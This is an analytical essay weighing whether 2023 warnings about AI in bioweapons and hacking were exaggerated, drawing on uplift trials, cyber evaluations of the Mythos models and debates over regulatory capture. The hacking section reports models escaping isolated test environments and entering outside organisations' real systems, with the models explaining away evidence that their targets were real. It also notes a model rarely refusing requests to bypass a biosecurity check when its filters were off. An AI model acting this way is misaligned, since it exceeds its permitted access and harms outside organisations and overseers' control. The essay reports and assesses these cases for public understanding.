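In November 2026, a second look at the data weakened the argument further. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI models. They focused on a task that began with choosing the right materials, which takes a computer but no manual skill. In the original count, 56 members of the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 of them succeeded, so hands-on work seemed to be the obstacle.

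The notebooks are evidence against that reading. Many of the 56 people had ordered several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41 per cent, about twice what the original count implied. Many of the other 27 had followed bad advice from the AI. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledged that some of them might have failed in the lab even with the right materials and method, so 41 per cent is an upper estimate.

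The finding partly supports the sceptics, because it means that the models of 2025 were worse at a desk-based step than their exam scores would lead you to expect. But an AI company can fix a wrong answer much more easily than a user's lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and RAND, reported that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly phrased questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but nobody seems to have published one yet.

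### Trained biologists and the models of 2026

People with some training in biology may be a greater worry than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a scholarly review, suggests that people with basic university training in the subject may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's earlier trial also suggested this. Evidence on trained people comes mainly from companies' tests of their own products, reported in system cards, the documents that describe each new model's abilities and safety tests.

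In April 2026 Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a known virus. Graders checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would have made the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average and did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. The ten who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6 errors. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical errors.

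These groups are tiny, so comparisons between them are unreliable. People who used an even older model, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those who used its successor, although the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day to spread their 16 hours over. The direction of the result is still believable. AI clearly improved what these biologists wrote, but their work wasn't good enough.

A second exercise that month asked ten biologists with doctorates to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophe. External graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to work. They noticed that the model tended to elaborate on participants' unworkable ideas instead of objecting to them. This would seriously handicap a real attacker with little expertise.

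The strongest sign of danger came in June, a few weeks before Amodei's forecast period ended. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on a defensive problem, protecting rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Six biologists, three of whom specialised in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all of the specialist teams. The teams finished their plans in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

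Every team in that exercise had the model, so there was no control group and the 72.5 days is the graders' guess. The ranking also did not fully hold in a repeat with five teams, described in Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1, published in September. The specialists came out slightly ahead, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without AI. The two exercises suggest that a good general biologist with a 2026 model can get close to a specialist on paper. That is a large change from 2023, and it would matter a great deal if it carried over to weapons.

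Biologists who tried to misuse Mythos 5.1 in a test gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. They complained that it presented guesses as facts and made errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch. No expert has yet rated one of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist.

Newer models have brought gradual gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quoted Anthropic's results for the model it released in November. Graders in that round of exercises estimated that AI had saved 15 working days, up from 8.4 for another recent model, but no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and is generally worried about it, thought the improvement was modest and doubted that such tests would give advance notice of a dangerous model.

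SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside check of OpenAI's latest model, describes the model as highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no "distinct step change".

### Judging the forecast

Amodei's sentence about a "substantial risk" that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" contains several predictions, and they have fared differently.

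He was right that AI would improve quickly. Within two years a model outscored most virologists on questions from their own field, and within three a beginner with AI outscored trained experts on some computer-based tasks. Bender's comparison of AI to a Magic 8 Ball cannot explain these results. AI's knowledge of biology followed the steep trend, although the 2018 warning from Brundage and colleagues about extrapolating from one task to another was a fair reason to doubt the forecast.

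On the evidence so far, he was wrong about "all the missing pieces". In the spring of 2026, biologists with doctorates were still producing protocols that would have failed, even though they were using one of the best models available without safeguards. Even the specialists who worry most about this danger still described it as a future one. In August 2026, a month after the forecast period closed, SecureBio published *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, about how governments should react if a model crosses "into dangerous biological capability".

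Whether many more people now have the means is harder to settle. AI had almost certainly not given them to many more beginners by the start of the forecast period, since the 2025 trial makes a large effect unlikely. The trial is also the fairest test of Blumenthal's remark that the worst dangers might be less than two years away, which looks like an exaggeration. No laboratory trial covers the end of the period.

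Anthropic tests its models for almost exactly the ability Amodei predicted. The threshold is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. In June 2026 the company wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5 had reached this threshold, and that it would treat the model as if it had. It took the same position in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September.

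A company can treat a model as dangerous as a precaution, without having found that it is. Critics would add that doing so also advertises the model's power. But Anthropic's caution also hurts the company, since its filters block legitimate biologists. And if Anthropic had wanted to claim that its chief executive's forecast had come true, it could have said so more plainly. Three years after the forecast, Amodei's own company apparently did not know whether he had been right.

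Amodei's forecast was about models without adequate safeguards. That condition is a good answer to Sacks, but it does not explain the trials' results. Hong and colleagues switched the filters off, and Anthropic's biologists used versions of the models with the safeguards removed, but the models still did not fill in the missing pieces.

The safeguards may matter more from now on, and they sometimes fail. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its external filters, the model rarely refused requests for help bypassing a biosecurity check. OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it, and the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. A developer cannot make such a correction to an open-weight model after releasing it.

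There is also some evidence about real users. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, described five cases, which Anthropic had disclosed in September, of scientists using Claude for biological research that worried the company. Five cases are very weak evidence, and the research may have been innocent, but they are more consistent with the trials than with the idea of a lone amateur using a chatbot.

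Amodei's prediction can't be scored definitively because he used the word "substantial" and gave no number. The prediction did not fully come true, which counts heavily against him if he meant a four-in-five chance, but not if he meant one in five. His spoken version deserves a harsher judgement because it omitted the condition about safeguards, leaving the senators with a firmer prediction than his evidence could support.

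The warnings did exaggerate, though not in the way critics usually alleged in 2023. Amodei described the chatbots of 2023 accurately, and AI improved at biology about as fast as he feared. But he and the people who repeated him overestimated how much of what it takes to make a weapon is knowledge that a chatbot can supply, and they probably set the date too early. How much too early depends on what a beginner could do in a laboratory with a model from 2026. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR's article, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

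## Did the warnings exaggerate what AI could do in hacking?

The 2023 warnings about hacking were much vaguer than the ones about biology. Amodei's detailed forecast to the Senate was about pathogens, and he mentioned hacking mainly as something to test for. Biden's executive order described a model that could find and exploit software flaws automatically, but the models of the time were far from able to do this. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that the best models of two years earlier could barely do beginners' tasks.

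Evidence of serious misuse came later. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, Fortune, 2025). Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described other cyber operations that it had disrupted. In both cases the evidence came from the company itself. The argument over Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, was a fuller test of the charge of hype because outsiders could examine some of the claims.

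### What Anthropic announced

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. Finding flaws and building exploits are different skills, but people on both sides of the Mythos dispute often treated them as the same.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it would not release to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at both skills. Mythos had reportedly found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

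Anthropic restricted the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. It expected other developers, some perhaps less careful, to have similar models soon, and wanted defenders to fix their software first. Anthropic also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous uses. It noted in the model's system card that its safety policy did not require the restriction.

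Anthropic worried most about Mythos's ability to build exploits. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos built working exploits 181 times in a test on flaws in the Firefox browser. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had also asked Mythos to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete exploit the next morning.

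The claims grew as other people repeated them, much as Amodei's had in 2023. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman imagined a teenager hacking the local power grid after school. Within days the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary had called in the heads of the largest American banks.

### The objections

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who works with the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic had left out how often the model raised false alarms, how it compared with existing security tools, and how much people had checked by hand. In Mashable's *Is Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing a PR stunt?* (2026), she accused the company of "purposely vague language" and wondered whether it was seeking more investment. She also pointed out that withholding the model made Anthropic look responsible while preventing experts from checking its claims.

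In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* (2026), Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, doubted the worst reports but praised Anthropic's restraint. He soon became more critical, concluding "We were played" in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* (2026). He objected that Anthropic had switched off a security barrier in its test, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models.

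His point about open-weight models came from an experiment by AISLE, a start-up with its own system for finding flaws. AISLE showed small, cheap models the code behind Anthropic's published examples, and they recognised several of the flaws. But AISLE gave them only the faulty section, often with a hint, whereas Mythos had to search whole programs. AISLE acknowledged this and called its result an upper limit on what the small models could do alone. The experiment is good evidence that cheap models can recognise a flaw once someone has narrowed down where to look, but poor evidence that they could have found these flaws themselves.

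Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* (2026) also counted the experiment twice. It cited AISLE's result alongside a similar finding from the head of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but a reader pointed out under the essay that the Hugging Face executive had only been quoting AISLE. Similarly, many of the 2023 warnings about biology could be traced to one classroom exercise.

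### Was the ability real?

The AI Security Institute ran its own tests. In the simpler ones, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete any of the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

The AI Security Institute also built simulated networks in which an attacker must carry out many steps in order. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos at first failed to complete "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site. The institute then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos, and published the results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

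| Model | "The Last Ones": full completions in 10 attempts | "Cooling Tower": full completions in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 3 |

These networks had no defenders watching them, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared attacking such networks to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The institute concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

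Marcus was right about the security barrier. Anthropic ran the Firefox test without the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage a malicious web page can do. Nearly every success also relied on the same two flaws, so the figure of 181 counts successful attempts rather than distinct attacks. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos still did better than earlier models. An outside tester found that Mythos could not discover a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Marcus's objection seriously weakens the headline number, but the institute's results do not depend on the Firefox test.

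Accidents during testing gave further evidence. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's real systems. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK institute had reported a separate incident in August, from a test in which the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

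In the three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude used basic techniques, so they are not evidence that it can beat strong defences. But the targets were real, which partly answers the goalkeeper objection. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything. All the Claude models were running without the safeguards in public versions, so an ordinary customer would have had more trouble getting the same behaviour. The OpenAI case is stronger evidence of skill because it involved a new flaw.

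The incidents were also partly a loss of control. Anthropic first described them as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

By 2026, AI could do what the executive order had described in 2023. Hacking happens entirely on computers, so it has no laboratory stage where good advice can fail to produce results, as it did in the biology trials. The 2023 warnings about hacking had little evidence behind them, but they have proved more accurate than the warnings about biology. None of the tests or intrusions came close to the blackout that Friedman imagined, and it is still unknown whether a model could carry out such an attack against competent defenders.

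### Was it a sudden leap?

Peter Swire, who teaches cybersecurity at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that a large fraction of professors in the field considered Mythos "pretty much what was expected". Newport noted that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 unknown flaws. On a public test of reproducing known flaws, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 per cent and Mythos 83.1 per cent. Newport considered this solid, incremental progress, though it also cut the failure rate by about half.

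The AI Security Institute measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can usually complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend, though the institute could not tell whether they marked a new trend. It had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and both models solved almost all of them, so its test had become too easy to measure them well.

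UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* observed that Mythos was roughly level with its rivals on short, isolated tasks. Its advantage appeared in long sequences of steps.

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI pooled about fifteen tests, most of them about building exploits, and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. On that estimate, steady progress would have produced a model like Mythos by about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some early comparisons that made it look equal to Mythos used an older version of Mythos or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Marcus had told his readers that Mythos was not "some off-trend exponential gain". He was probably wrong about exploits, although a seven-month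 jump is also considerably smaller than much of the press coverage implied.

In May 2026 the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 262 per cent above its 2025 level. A better model may have caused the rise, but the $100 million in free use may also have done so, since more searching with older models would have turned up more flaws too. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox after using Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version, but the two searches may not have been equally thorough.

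The least flattering result came from curl, a data-transfer tool that people had already checked heavily, including with other AI systems. Mythos reported five problems, but only one was a real vulnerability, and a minor one, according to the lead maintainer's post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026). He saw no evidence that Mythos found problems any better than earlier tools. A community effort later found 18 more flaws, one of them 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, so there had been more for Mythos to find.

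Khlaaf's request for a comparison with existing tools is therefore still unanswered when it comes to finding flaws. Answering it would require testing Mythos, older models and conventional tools on the same code with the same budget, and nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Did the announcement also work as marketing?

The warnings clearly did exaggerate what AI could do in hacking, and several people who took the threat seriously said so. In The Star's report *Mythos AI alarm bells*, David Sacks, who also accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, said the world had "no choice" but to take the danger seriously, but complained of the company's "history of scare tactics". In the same report, the security specialist Alex Stamos accepted that AI hackers were a real threat but mocked Anthropic for presenting such a dangerous product with cute cartoons. The security expert Bruce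 Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026).

The best reply is that Anthropic gave up sales by holding Mythos back. 80,000 Hours' podcast *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) argued that the company was losing billions in revenue. The sceptical essay *Against Credulous AI Hype* quotes the podcast's figures, which show Anthropic's annualised revenue had just risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. Customers would therefore probably have paid a great deal for the model. This counts against the idea that Anthropic invented the danger. But a company can lose sales now and gain in reputation, and there were already rumours that Anthropic would sell shares to the public. The partners were also going to pay for Mythos once their free use ran out.

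Lost revenue is evidence of sincerity, not accuracy. Anthropic's choice of examples is better evidence of how it wanted the model to look. Its announcement featured three flaws, including one in FFmpeg that had gone unnoticed for 16 years despite five million chances to catch it. The announcement did not mention that this flaw was not critical and would be hard to turn into a working exploit, as Carlini and colleagues wrote in their technical post the same day.

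### Could outsiders check the claims?

Outsiders mostly could not check the claims in April, because developers had fixed fewer than one per cent of the flaws and describing the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published digital fingerprints of documents about unfixed flaws so they could later prove what they had known. They reported that human experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity ratings in 89 per cent of cases.

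Schneier and David Lie called all this a "highlight reel" in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. A model that finds every real flaw may also report thousands that do not exist, and agreement about severity is not evidence of how often that happens.

Anthropic answered much of this in its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). It reported that outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that Mythos had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6 per cent were real, but only 62.4 per cent deserved one of those two ratings. False alarms were therefore less common than critics had feared, but Mythos exaggerated severity more often than the April figure had suggested. The model had probably filtered its own reports before anyone else saw them, as it had in April, so the rate of false alarms in its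 raw output is still unknown.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, checked Anthropic's public ledger when the project was nearly five months old. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), he reports that developers had fixed 202 flaws and Anthropic had withdrawn 245, out of 26,153 findings. Among the flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, about twice as many as its ledger.

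The tiny share of findings that had been fixed is weaker evidence of hype than it appears. Fewer than one in ten findings had reached a maintainer, because people had to confirm each one first, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down. Even after a flaw is confirmed and reported, it can go unfixed for months. The severity ratings are harder to excuse, because Anthropic had centered its announcement on "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" and maintainers disagreed with a large share of the ratings they had seen. Schneier overstated the opposite case when he wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models, because he would have needed the data he accused Anthropic of withholding to show that.

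Khlaaf's question about human labour now has a partial answer. Anthropic says Mythos found nearly all the flaws without help after an initial instruction. But the company's researchers designed the search, and Anthropic acknowledges that people must review the findings, which limits how fast it can disclose them.

Access has since widened. In October, Anthropic let security professionals apply to use its strongest models under three levels of vetting. METR had already agreed to investigate the four intrusions, with access to transcripts and staff. But METR is working under a contract with Anthropic, and the UK institute tested Mythos because Anthropic gave it the model. Schneier and Lie had asked for independent audits and mandatory publication of overall results, which would not require a company's consent.

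## Did the rules that followed favour the leading labs?

Only a law could make AI companies accept audits they had not agreed to, and critics of the 2023 warnings expected the companies to shape any such law to suit themselves. That prediction can now be checked against the rules that were proposed or passed. Two senators proposed licences for AI models, Biden ordered companies to report on their largest ones, and California's governor vetoed one safety bill and signed another. New York, Illinois and the European Union also passed laws.

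### What would count as capture

In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, established firms welcome strict regulation because it keeps newcomers out. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the well-known example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a large airline flying the main routes). Frontier AI meets all three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, argues make capture more likely: technology changes fast, companies know far more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

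*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition of capture. A policy counts only if it both goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers, so a rule that a company lobbied for isn't capture if it benefits the public. The definition also covers rules that are too weak.

Early in 2024 the researchers held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and others, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Most did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about its influence. A majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were doubtful. One said AI companies were not trying to build barriers because they had yet to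 succeed commercially. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

The sample was small, and Wei held a fellowship at RAND, which was part of the dispute. But the interviews took place before any American state had passed a law on frontier models, so the answers can serve as predictions.

The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which makes "the public interest" hard to use as a test. Four other things are easier to observe:

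- who asked for the rule;
- who bears its cost;
- whom it keeps out of the market;
- whether the leading labs resist it once it is about to bind them.

A company's resistance to a law is probably the most informative evidence, because a company that fights a law spends money and loses goodwill. Support is harder to interpret. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to match them.

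### One fixed cost, two developers

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Raji expected licensing to entrench the largest companies, while Open Philanthropy's Mike Levine expected rules for frontier models to spare start-ups, which were building less dangerous systems.

An example shows when each of them is right. Suppose a law requires tests, audits and paperwork that cost a company of any size $10 million a year. One version of the law covers every developer, and another exempts those that spend less than $100 million a year on their models.

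| Imaginary developer | Yearly spending on models | Cost of complying, no exemption | Cost of complying, with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $2 billion | 0.5% of spending | 0.5% of spending |
| Small | $40 million | 25% of spending | Nothing |
| Growing | $120 million | 8.3% of spending | 8.3% of spending |

Without the exemption, the small developer would spend 50 times the leader's share of its budget on complying with the law, as Raji feared. The exemption gives the small developer an advantage, as Levine said, but it doesn't help the growing company, which has just become big enough to challenge the leader and pays nearly 17 times the leader's share. Lawmakers can reduce this burden by setting the threshold high or by phasing in the duties.

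The table leaves out two ways rules can hurt a company. A company that needs a licence also has to wait for officials to decide, and they may refuse. And a start-up that builds on someone else's open-weight model can be exempt from a law but still suffer if the law leads the original developer to stop releasing models.

### The licensing plan

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published their plan on 7 September 2023. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), as recorded in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as face recognition. To get a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents.

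The plan had no exemption for small companies, so Raji's objection applied to it. A small firm selling face-recognition software would have needed a licence just as OpenAI would. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted strict rules, supported the plan but wrote in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* that the final bill must include specific criteria for which systems need a licence.

In other ways the plan was a poor gift to the leading labs. It would have let people sue AI companies over breaches of privacy and civil rights, made developers disclose essential information about their training data, and given people a right to human review of decisions that AI made about them. These were closer to the ethics scholars' demands than to Altman's. The senators had also thought about capture, and wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff "to mitigate capture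 and revolving door concerns". (The revolving door is the movement of people between an industry and the offices that regulate it.)

Altman was the best-known person asking for licences, but he was not the only one. Matheny of RAND recommended them to the House Science Committee. The director of CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Matheny had founded, told the same committee that the country might need a new agency "to license AI software".

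The labs disagreed about licensing. In June 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, tweeted that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Raji had named Anthropic as one of the companies that licences would protect, so Clark's opposition is evidence against a joint plan by the labs. That evidence is weaker because a month later Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the Senate to require tests before release, which could work much like a licence.

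The senators' plan never became law, and OpenAI stopped supporting the idea. In May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be disastrous. In 2023 he had said that licensing was meant for systems more capable than those then on sale. Models had improved a great deal since, so by his own earlier reasoning the case for licences had become stronger. A company that wanted licences to keep out competitors would have kept asking for them. Altman's reversal makes this classic form of regulatory capture less likely, but it also strengthens the suspicion that his 2023 request was partly public relations.

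### Reports to the government, and their repeal

The reporting duty in Biden's executive order applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That was several times the usual outside estimate of the computing used to train GPT-4, so only a few very rich companies could expect to reach it soon. For models trained mainly on biological data, the order set a threshold one thousand times lower. A start-up or a university group could reach that threshold, and would have found the paperwork a heavier burden than a large company would.

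RAND had influenced the order's reporting requirement, but that requirement seems unlikely to have kept anyone out of the market. Trump's repeal of the order in January 2025 mainly benefited the companies large enough to have been reporting.

Government testing later returned through agreements with the companies. The CHRO Association's *Trump Administration Reverses Course Increasing Oversight of AI* describes deals under which the Commerce Department's AI centre tests models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. According to the Center for American Progress, the department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June 2026, ten days after an executive order disclaimed any power to license models, and the public lost access to both. Officials also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal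 Frontier AI Governance* called the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". The United States had come close to licensing, and the first companies to lose by it were Anthropic and OpenAI, two of those that licences were supposed to protect.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024, is the best test of the charge. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It also covered modified versions if the modification cost at least $10 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, tell the public the truth about it and submit to audits. If a model contributed to a catastrophe, a court could have considered the plan's quality when deciding whether the developer was liable.

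Most of the leading labs fought this bill, though they should have liked it if they wanted safety rules to shut out small competitors. OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing it on 21 August. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, argued that regulation should come from the federal government and that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill". Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with objections, according to ThePrint, and Microsoft sent lawmakers a critical letter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asked Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto. Elon Musk, who owned the rival lab xAI, supported the bill.

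Anthropic's position was in between. It had offered to support the bill if lawmakers amended it, and they adopted many of the changes it proposed. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) then judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Amodei wrote that the burden was feasible "for companies like ours" and that the bill would largely exempt smaller developers. He noted that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had safety plans of the kind required, while some other companies had none.

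That last remark sounds much like the staffer's theory about companies that want their own practices made compulsory, but if that theory were right, Google and OpenAI should have supported the bill too, and they did not. Anthropic's amendments also don't look like an attempt to keep out competitors, since a company with that aim would hardly have asked for a weaker regulator. Anthropic objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred and to a new state agency with power to issue prescriptive guidance, and lawmakers then dropped the agency. More likely, Anthropic wanted a law that it could accept and that might also have made its rivals more careful.

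Opponents argued that the bill's testing requirements and other safety provisions would hurt start-ups and open-source developers, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported. The $100 million threshold is a good answer for most start-ups' own models, but it doesn't help people who depended on Meta's free models and feared that Meta would stop releasing them.

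Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he criticised it for covering only the largest and most expensive models, since "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The exemption that protected small companies thus became a reason to reject the bill. His criticism was reasonable for biology, where a specialised model may need relatively little computing power, and Biden's order had set a lower threshold for this reason. But a law that covered small models would have been much more open to Raji's objection. The companies were clearly on the winning side, but nobody has shown that their letters caused the veto.

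### The laws that passed

The European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener, in September, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December.

| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents |
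| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
| EU, AI Act | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, which the law presumes to carry "systemic risk" | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft |

All three sets of rules put most of the cost of compliance on the largest developers, and none requires a licence. The European law comes closest to what Raji feared, because smaller developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. It exempts open-source models from some of these requirements, unless they pose systemic risk.

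Several companies resisted even these rules. Anthropic was the only major lab to back SB 53, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). In November 2025, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it would spend money to defeat Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had lobbied in Europe to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. One of the lobbyists was Cédric O, a former French official who became a co-founder of the start-up Mistral. Mistral was a challenger, so its resistance is consistent with the rules threatening to burden newcomers, but any company that would rather not be regulated might have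 resisted too.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does had become law. In New York, for example, the legislature voted to ban large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban.

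This is close to what most of the experts had feared in early 2024. A company that already publishes a safety framework loses little when a law requires one. Still, the public gains something from these laws. In its letter about SB 1047, Anthropic had complained that nothing stopped a company from misleading people about its safety plan or test results, and a law that makes such statements binding changes that. Whether the result counts as capture depends on whether stricter rules would have served the public better, and people will answer that differently according to how serious they think the danger is.

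In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a darker view. They identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms around the negotiation of the EU's law and three international AI summits. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest is at stake. A count of instances does not measure how much each one changed the law. But if the leading labs had mainly been using fear to win strict rules, talk of catastrophe should have been among the most common arguments.

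### A rule that someone else would pay for

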